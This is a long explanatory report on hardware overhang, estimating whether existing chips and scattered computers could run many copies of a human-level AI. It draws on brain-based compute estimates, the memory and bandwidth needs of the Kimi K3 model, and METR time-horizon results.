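# Could existing computers run a human-level AI? Distributed computing, hardware overhang and AI risk

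## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In AI forecasting, a hardware overhang means that the world already has enough computers to run many copies of a powerful AI when somebody first writes the software for it. This can happen because chips and software improve on separate schedules. Companies buy chips for the AI they can build now, and those chips will still be in use if someone finds a much better program next year. If the software for a human-level AI appeared tomorrow, existing machines might be able to run many copies of it, perhaps millions. By late 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. Hardware overhang comes up in arguments about AI risk because a million human-level AIs arriving at once would change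 the world faster than one AI running on an expensive machine in a single data center.

### Four separate questions

"Could existing computers run a human-level AI?" combines at least four questions. Could any existing installation, such as a big data center, run one such AI? Could scattered machines, such as home computers and office servers, run one over the ordinary internet (an arrangement known as distributed computing)? Could existing machines also train the AI, meaning produce it in the first place? How many copies could run at once?

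Training a model can take far more hardware than running it. In a comment on *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post by Zach Stein-Perlman on the blog of the forecasting group AI Impacts, one reader guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs (the kind of chip that does most AI work) and that about 8 could run it. If that is roughly right, a company with a single server could run a model it could not train. Evidence that scattered computers cannot train a human-level AI would then not show that they cannot run one once somebody has the finished file. According to a reply on the blog, one training run could therefore take the world from nobody having some capability to anyone with the file running many copies of a model that has it.

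In this report, human-level AI means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do, at roughly a person's speed. Without the speed requirement, the answer would trivially be yes, because an old laptop can carry out any computation that fits on its disk if given enough time. A copy is one separately working instance of the AI, counted as working at about one person's speed.

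### Running a model and training one

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model has 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. That is nearly three times the memory of one Nvidia GB200, a recent AI chip, but a rack of 72 such chips can hold them with memory left over.

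Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to produce output. Text goes in as tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word, and comes out one token at a time. For each new token the chips multiply weights by numbers that stand for the text so far, pick the next token, add it to the text and start again. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Every weight in use costs two of them, a multiplication and an addition, so

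FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active weights

plus a further amount that grows with the length of the text. (Many models use only some of their weights for any given token, and those are the active ones.)

A model with 30 billion active weights needs 60 billion FLOP per token. Generating 40 tokens per second, which is faster than people read, therefore takes 2.4 × 10^12 operations per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, one H100 could run about 400 instances of the model at once.

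In practice it would fall well short, mostly because of memory. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply by it, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes it can fetch per second. The rack in Epoch AI's example fetches 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through Kimi's 500 gigabytes takes about 0.87 milliseconds, however little arithmetic follows. Operators compensate by serving many users from the same pass. But the system also has to store intermediate results for each user's text, which take up about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, adding users raises the rack's total output until there are about 870. With texts of 25,000 tokens, the gains stop at about 130. Real chips do worse than this. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of a sister model, the fit implied that the chips reached about 65% of their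 advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth.

Training is the computation that makes the model. The chips do similar arithmetic over trillions of tokens of text, or over practice tasks, while the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations, which have to be done only once, while running is measured in FLOP/s, the rate the hardware has to sustain. Slow hardware can in principle train a model if its owner waits long enough, possibly for centuries, but it can't run a model at a person's speed.

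*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), by the forum author devrandom, gives an example of the gap between the two. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 GPU can run the finished model at a total of about 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 50 instances at 40 tokens per second each. So when training ended, the same cluster could have run 1.2 million instances (50 × 24,000). Llama 3 70B is far from human-level, and devrandom assumes that the ratio would carry over to a human-level AI. The ratio might even grow with model size. The reader who made the guess about GPT-4 estimated that a model three times as large takes nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run. The extra factor of three in training makes sense if developers also give larger models more data.

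Scattered machines are also limited by latency, the delay before a message sent by one machine reaches another. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that even inside a data center, a chip gets data from the memory on its own board orders of magnitude faster than from a different board. The ordinary internet is slower still. In the simplest setup, a language model must finish each token before starting the next, so the delays add up. If each token had to pass through ten machines in turn, with a delay of 50 milliseconds at every step, the model would write two tokens per second even if the chips were infinitely fast.

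Chips differ so much that counting the world's hardware requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on short, coarse numbers, now common in AI) by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. People in the field use "compute" to mean either computing capacity or the amount of computation done with it.

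H100-equivalents measure arithmetic but not memory, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page includes a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore a decent first estimate of how much hardware there is, but a rougher estimate of how much AI it can run.

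### What people mean by "overhang"

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the definition that opened this section. There is an overhang if "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time developers have the software, and if owners can divert that hardware to running them. Otherwise, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and the first powerful AIs stay rare. Whether there is an overhang therefore depends on how much hardware exists when the software arrives and how much the software needs, so a list of chips is not enough to identify one.

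The many-copies idea predates 2018. Anders Sandberg used the phrase in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk with Carl Shulman, as part of an argument that AI would improve more abruptly if it arrived late. They reasoned that if hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing as its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies. If software is the bottleneck, the available computing will have grown beyond what one AI needs, so many copies can start at once.

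The first half of that looks weaker now than it did in 2010, because it treats running the AI as the expensive part. With language models, training has been the expensive part, and a developer who spends everything on it ends up owning a cluster that can run a great many copies of the model. So a hardware-limited project can still produce an overhang if something close to devrandom's ratio holds.

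Other people use the word in sometimes very different ways. Stein-Perlman complained in *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) that he had seen researchers use several definitions. When he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, he got different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists.

Stein-Perlman thought that meaning was useless. He argued that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train a human-level AI, so the statement is true almost regardless of the facts and nothing depends on it. One reader objected that it does matter whether a few findable insights would make AI much cheaper. I think both have a point, and that specifying the software resolves the disagreement.

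"Enough hardware" has a definite meaning only if we specify the level of software, such as today's language models or the workings of the human brain.

A second meaning concerns training. Stein-Perlman proposed, as a standard definition, that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In *Cruxes for overhang* he measures it in orders of magnitude, so a company that trains with 10^26 FLOP and could soon train with 10^28 has an overhang of two. This is the meaning that matters most in debates about pausing AI development, and it doesn't involve counting copies.

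Contributors to LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, use a third meaning, in which a computing overhang is a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Their example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* gives much the same definition, that there is enough compute but the algorithms are suboptimal. Such an improvement in algorithms is one way to produce an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because if a program needs a thousandth of the hardware, the same computers can run a thousand times as many copies.

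Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether there is an overhang. One might say there is none, because the leading companies already train on every chip they can get. The other might say there is an enormous one, because those same chips could run a million copies of the resulting AI. Heavier spending on training shrinks the overhang in the first speaker's sense and enlarges it in the second speaker's, which is the sense AI Impacts uses. Stein-Perlman advised defining the term at every use or avoiding it.

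The rest of this report uses "hardware overhang" as AI Impacts does, to mean having enough hardware to run many copies of human-level AI software when that software first exists. Devrandom also prefers this definition, as the closest to the original use. Another advantage is that we can try to calculate an overhang defined this way.

### From hardware to copies

The calculation is a division, and both terms are uncertain. Only some of the existing hardware is usable. Much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top AI companies, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out, so no single developer could simply switch it to a new program. Much of it is also already in use. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that token production capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year and demand by a factor of about 10. Diverting chips to a new AI would mean taking them from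 paying customers. A sufficiently valuable AI might well justify that, but it would require contracts and time.

Estimates of what one copy needs are even less certain. Devrandom's figure of 1.2 million instances assumes that each runs at 40 tokens per second. A commenter under the same post put human thought at roughly 9 tokens per second, and at that speed the same cluster would run over 5 million instances. The commenter also argued that memory would be the tighter limit. If a human-level AI needed 100 trillion weights, and each instance needed private working memory equal to 1% of the size of those weights, a million instances would take on the order of 10 million GPUs. That is ten GPUs per copy, whereas devrandom's estimate has fifty copies on each GPU, a 500-fold difference.

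So the order of work is to estimate what one copy needs, first from the human brain and then from AI systems that already run, and to ask separately what it would take to train one. Then come the count of the world's hardware, the test of whether scattered machines belong in that count, and the allowance for better software. The rest is one line:

**usable hardware ÷ the need of one copy = the number of copies**

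## Estimating the computing a human-level AI needs from the human brain

The human brain does human-level intellectual work on about 20 watts, so it is a natural basis for estimating how much computing one copy of a human-level AI needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods of estimating the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts, who often disagreed.

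He explains the logic with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only existing bridge is steel. If you can work out how many bricks would replace that much steel, that number will be enough, though a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, an estimate from the brain gives an amount of computing that is enough for the tasks a brain can do, given the right software. That software may be very hard to find, and knowing the amount of computing doesn't help anyone find it.

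The estimate also covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use. Real chips often don't, which matters a lot when people try to name an actual machine.

### Counting spikes

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fiber that meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. An arriving spike pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires too. Carlsmith's main method, which he calls mechanistic, asks how much arithmetic would reproduce this traffic well enough to do what the brain does:

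10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Because the sum uses the brain's own firing rate, the result already includes the requirement that the AI work at a person's speed.

Several older estimates put the firing rate at about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. He cites a calculation by Lennie (2003) that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the calculation is wrong and the true average is 10, the top of the range goes up tenfold.

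The low figure of one FLOP per spike is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for a more complicated synapse. One published estimate includes 40 FLOP just to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. This takes from about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, for the simple units in artificial neural networks, to about a million for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s again. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits in the same range. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical messengers and the activity of non-neuronal cells, because most experts with an opinion didn't expect them to account for most of the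 brain's computation.

The agreement between these ranges is less impressive than it looks because the estimates were not independent. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike and then noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover the other items.

The sum could be far too low. It counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas a simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second for the synapses alone. Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models assume. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose work Carlsmith discusses, trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and they needed seven layers to do it well. That network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed one, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

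I would be a mistake to read that as a measurement of what a neuron computes, though.

Simulating a system can take more computing than the system itself can do, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought a smaller network might predict spikes equally well, and they were trying to predict individual spikes more precisely than the brain may need.

The sum could also be too high. Carlsmith applies the same method to the V100, an Nvidia chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times per second, so one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the method overestimates it by a factor of about 200,000. The method may overestimate brains too. In one analysis, about 10 variables described the joint activity of thousands of neighboring neurons,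 and a program might only need to track those variables. Overall, Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more convincing than the reasons for a higher one.

### Three other methods

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Moravec treated the retina as detecting edges and motion, which in his experience with robot vision took about 100 calculations per patch of the image. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, one per patch, and the eye takes in about ten distinct images per second:

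10^6 fibers × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is very roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

The retina does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's actual output use 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per output cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling them up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because nobody had yet shown that the networks need to be that large.

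He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, using a program that classifies photographs about as well as people do. The program needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second. To scale up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computing the program would need to be as robust as human vision. His guesses lead to totals between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He isn't sure the question about the share makes sense, and compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

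The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases at least 8 bits. A computer running on the same power could therefore do at most about 10^21 such operations per second.

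This isn't a strict limit on what the brain's work requires, because a computation can in principle erase almost nothing. But several of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the true requirement was far lower. One spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase a bit, so the brain doesn't seem to operate near the physical minimum.

The last method estimates the brain's computing power from its communication. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) puts the brain at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, based on how fast its neurons pass messages and how much arithmetic human-built computers do for a given rate of messages. The method's weak point is the assumption that brains and computers have a similar ratio of arithmetic to communication. Carlsmith did not vet these figures.

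AI Impacts also gave a 30% chance that hardware matching a brain already existed for the cost of hiring a human. It put that cost at about $2.6 million, based on hiring a person at $100 an hour around the clock for three years.

### What the methods add up to

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that matching it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. These figures equal one and one million H100-equivalents, respectively. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the whole range of mechanistic estimates.

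Much larger estimates exist, but they are mostly for simulating a brain rather than matching its abilities. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take anywhere from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Attendees at a workshop on brain simulation seemed to favor a level of detail that requires between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. That might be the right range for copying a particular person's brain. A human-level AI only has to match the brain's abilities, so there is no reason to simulate molecules unless those abilities depend on them.

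### Could one gaming card do it?

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gives a bolder estimate. Byrnes put a 75% chance on a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card being able to run a human-level AI at human speed. He sets a demanding standard, an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he allows about three years of improvement after the method becomes widely known.

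Byrnes lowers two of the figures in Carlsmith's calculation. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher number seems to come from assuming that every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is enough. His estimate is therefore 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the card can do about 8 × 10^13.

He then argues that even this is generous, because a program doesn't have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is enormously faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, but looser imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

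Byrnes lowers the estimate by a factor of about 100 for this and acknowledges that he doesn't justify the number. The examples show that exact imitation is wasteful, but not how wasteful one FLOP per spike is, since that model already leaves out nearly all of the neuron's biology. The people who wrote the loose imitations also knew what the console was supposed to do, while nobody knows what most of the brain is supposed to do.

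The memory requirement is harder to meet. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the AI would need 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times what the card holds. Byrnes replies that synapses also do the brain's calculating, so a thousand of them might share one piece of information. To estimate the amount of information, he compares people with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes, and that it holds about 100 times as much information as a person does on the subjects it covers. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up 1 gigabyte. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes.

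In June 2024 he weakened this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books, including phone books. At a megabyte per book, those alone would come to 9 gigabytes.

The change affects his bandwidth check. The card reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes 100 times per second, which Byrnes thinks is very likely enough for human-speed thought. It could go through 100 gigabytes only ten times per second, and that much data wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He kept his probabilities the same, partly because people don't seem to search their whole memory with every thought. For example, someone can look at a painting and not notice that it resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions it. If most knowledge is unused at any moment, a program could keep it in slower storage. That is plausible,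 but the single-card claim then depends on software that reliably fetches the right data.

Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. He also worries that his argument about memory is confused, and that an AI would need 10 to 100 terabytes after all.

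### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, argued that compressing a network's knowledge into less memory means doing more computing each time you use it. On this view, the brain spreads its knowledge over so many synapses because that reduces the computing needed to think, and Byrnes's low estimates for memory and FLOP/s can't both be right.

Byrnes responded by estimating that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language, then a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. So GPT-3, the more compact model, seems to do a vaguely similar amount of thinking with a tenth of the arithmetic, when Cannell's argument implies it should need more. Cannell replied that GPT-3's figure was closer to 8 × 10^11 and that the brain's could be as low as 3 × 10^11, which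 makes them about equal. The comparison can't settle much with inputs this rough, but it does count against the idea that compression vastly increases the computing a model needs.

Cannell also objected that graphics cards are poorly suited to brain-like networks. A card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Most pairs of neurons in the brain have no synapse between them, so a card would spend most of its operations multiplying by zero. Cannell estimated that a brain-like network would take about 10^17 FLOP/s on such hardware. The hardware would also have to fetch about one byte for every operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 delivers 10^12, so one brain-sized network would need about 100 cards.

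Byrnes replies that programmers don't have to copy the brain's layout. If a group of a hundred neurons performs one function, a program can perform that function directly, without simulating the neurons. That could well be right, but it assumes that somebody will understand the function.

The bandwidth objection also matters less for an overhang than for a single gaming PC, because many copies with the same weights can run in a data center and share each fetch from memory. Today's language models serve many users at once this way. The saving shrinks if each copy keeps learning while it works and changes its own weights, as Byrnes expects a human-level AI to do.

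An engineer who works on AI chips worked out a pessimistic case in the comments, assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all updating 1,000 times per second. The arithmetic would take only 17 H100s at their peak speed, but the weights would fill 68 terabytes. He concluded that one copy would need about 960 data-center GPUs, costing $24 million. Even so, Meta's cluster of 24,000 GPUs could have held 25 copies.

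### The 1995 home computer

Byrnes quotes a far stronger claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably write a human-equivalent AI for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got one running on a 1995 home computer, though he thought that might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

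Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim. He cites a critic who pointed out that doing a few operations on every pixel of a video feed would exceed the 286's speed. He adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects can't hold enough knowledge to get by in a complicated world. That is about 600 times less than even his own figure of 10 gigabytes. A text-only AI could avoid the video objection, but the memory objection also applies to typical home computers in 1995, which had no more than 16 megabytes.

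The overhang argument doesn't need Yudkowsky's claim, which is too speculative to use in counting copies. In defense of the old machines, one commenter argued that a 1995 computer might be able to design better hardware for itself, since it could hold the genome of a simple bacterium. But the better hardware would then be running the human-level AI.

### Choosing a figure

A table makes it easier to see how much depends on the method.

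| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Retina, edges and motion (Moravec) | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Retina, newer neural networks (Carlsmith) | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10 to 100,000 |
| Visual cortex (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.01 to 300 |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 10 to 340 |
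| Energy ceiling (Carlsmith) | about 10^21 | 1,000,000 |
| Trimmed spike count (Byrnes) | up to 10^14 | up to 0.1 |

A sensible central estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, or one H100-equivalent per copy, with an ordinary range of error from 10^13 to 10^17. Anyone who distrusts simple models of neurons has reason to lean toward 10^17. The median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2023 was also higher, at 3 × 10^17, for an AI that met a lower standard than matching von Neumann. Estimates of the memory needed range from 100 gigabytes to 100 terabytes. At the upper end, memory would determine how many chips a copy needs, regardless of the FLOP/s.

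A human-level AI that ran at a person's speed on 10^13 FLOP/s would show that 10^15 is too high. This may happen, because the brain did not evolve for office work or science. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that superhuman chess takes much less computation than an insect's brain performs, though he thought science makes better use of a human brain than chess does.

Showing that the figure is too low is harder. An AI that needed 10^18 FLOP/s might just have wasteful software, so better evidence would have to come from neuroscience. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living cortical neuron a task that takes a large artificial network, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out most of what neurons do, though Christiano was very skeptical that the neuron would learn the task. If researchers repeatedly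 tried and failed to shrink their models of the retina, that would also suggest the figure is too low.

These figures may also mislead about a hardware overhang, because the overhang depends on how efficient the software is when it first exists. The brain shows what good software could achieve, but the first human-level AI may be much less efficient. Byrnes doubts that it will need one of the world's largest clusters, because far more people experiment on small ones, and a startup or university group could find a better method and get it working on the hardware it has. So far, though, the most capable models have come from companies with enormous clusters. If that continues, the computing that current AI systems use is a better guide than the brain to how much the first human-level AI will need. The brain is more useful for estimating how far that amount could fall afterward.

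## Estimating it from AI systems that already run

Estimates from the brain begin with a count of synapses and a guess about what each one does, but the corresponding numbers for an AI model that already runs may be published in its specifications. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the Chinese model K3, whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any given token. It was the largest open model yet when Moonshot released it in July 2026, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed it just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

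Outsiders have to estimate these figures for most American models, and their estimates can be far off. The same article, published before Moonshot released the weights, estimated K3's active parameters at 50 billion, less than half the true number. Epoch AI could only place GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, between 50 billion and 300 billion. K3 falls within that range, so it is a reasonable example of what a leading model needs.

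### What one conversation needs

At two operations per active parameter, K3 needs about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Writing 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, takes 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.4% of what an H100 can do.

K3 needs far more memory than that suggests. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to stay in memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes at least 18 of them.

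The chips also have to read the active weights for every token. K3 has 104 billion of them at half a byte each, which comes to 52 gigabytes. At 20 tokens per second, that requires about 1 terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, roughly a third of what one H100 provides. One conversation with K3 therefore needs the memory capacity of 18 H100s, but only a third of one H100's bandwidth and 1/240 of its arithmetic capacity.

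Bandwidth also limits how fast a single conversation can go:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

An RTX 4090 reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes per second, which would limit K3 to 19 tokens per second. About 60 of these cards could hold the weights, but using 60 doesn't necessarily make the model faster. If each card holds a layer or two and passes its results to the next card, only one card is reading at any moment, so the limit is still 19 tokens per second. Splitting every layer across all the cards would let them read at the same time, but they would have to exchange results at each of K3's 93 layers for every token, which is practical only over very fast links.

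The chips also need memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results from each conversation. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Kimi K2.6, the older model in Epoch AI's memory calculation, stores about 35 kilobytes per token, or 3.5 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens.

K3 should need less memory than K2.6 for a text of the same length. In 69 of its layers, the mechanism that relates a token to earlier ones compresses those earlier tokens into a record of fixed size. Only the other 24 layers store data for every token. If each of those stores as much as one of K2.6's 61 layers, a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 1.4 gigabytes. The longest text K3 can handle, about a million tokens, would take about 14 gigabytes.

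| Kimi K3 | How to calculate it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 2.8 × 10^12 × half a byte | 1.4 TB |
| Arithmetic per token | 2 × 1.04 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP |
| Arithmetic at 20 tokens per second | 20 × 2.1 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Reading per token, one conversation | 1.04 × 10^11 × half a byte | 52 GB |
| Cache for 100,000 tokens | about 14 KB per token | 1.4 GB |

### Sharing the weights among many users

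Using eighteen H100s for one conversation would be very expensive, so operators share each reading of the weights among a batch of conversations. With K3, the savings grow slowly with batch size because different tokens use different experts. Each token uses 1/56 of the experts, so the average expert processes one token at each step in a batch of 56 conversations and about 18 in a batch of 1,000. With 1,000 conversations, the chips read the entire 1.4 terabytes of weights at each step, which is 1.4 gigabytes per conversation, compared with 52 gigabytes for a conversation running alone.

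The caches limit how much batching can help, because conversations usually can't share them. If each of the 1,000 texts is 100,000 tokens long, the chips must read another 1.4 gigabytes of cache per conversation at every step, as much as the conversation's share of the weights. A larger batch would reduce only that share. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) likewise notes that K3's use of few experts saves on parameters but not on long texts.

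To serve those 1,000 conversations, Epoch AI's rack of 72 GB200 chips would have to read 2.8 terabytes per step. At a realistic 30% of the advertised bandwidth, a step takes 16 milliseconds, so each conversation gets about 60 tokens per second. K3's commercial service ran at 62 tokens per second. The close match is partly luck, since Moonshot's batch sizes and chips may be quite different.

The rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s and would produce 60,000 tokens per second in total, or about 330 per H100-equivalent. A conversation at 20 tokens per second then needs 0.06 of an H100-equivalent, about 1/300 of the 18 chips it would need if it ran alone. Multiplying by the weights would use only about 7% of the rack's peak arithmetic speed, which is within the 5% to 30% that Epoch AI assumes for running models in general.

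Memory is the tighter limit when texts are long, even in a large batch. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures hardware in H100-equivalents almost throughout, but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run.

### Are these models human-level?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people ten hours.

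In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and says that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

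The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's original analysis to allow for errors in the times people took to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure has the same error, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

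Time horizons are also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even a very long horizon on software tasks would not make a model human-level, because a human-level AI has to do nearly all intellectual work, which current models can't. They are weakest at work that takes judgment and where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical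 arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

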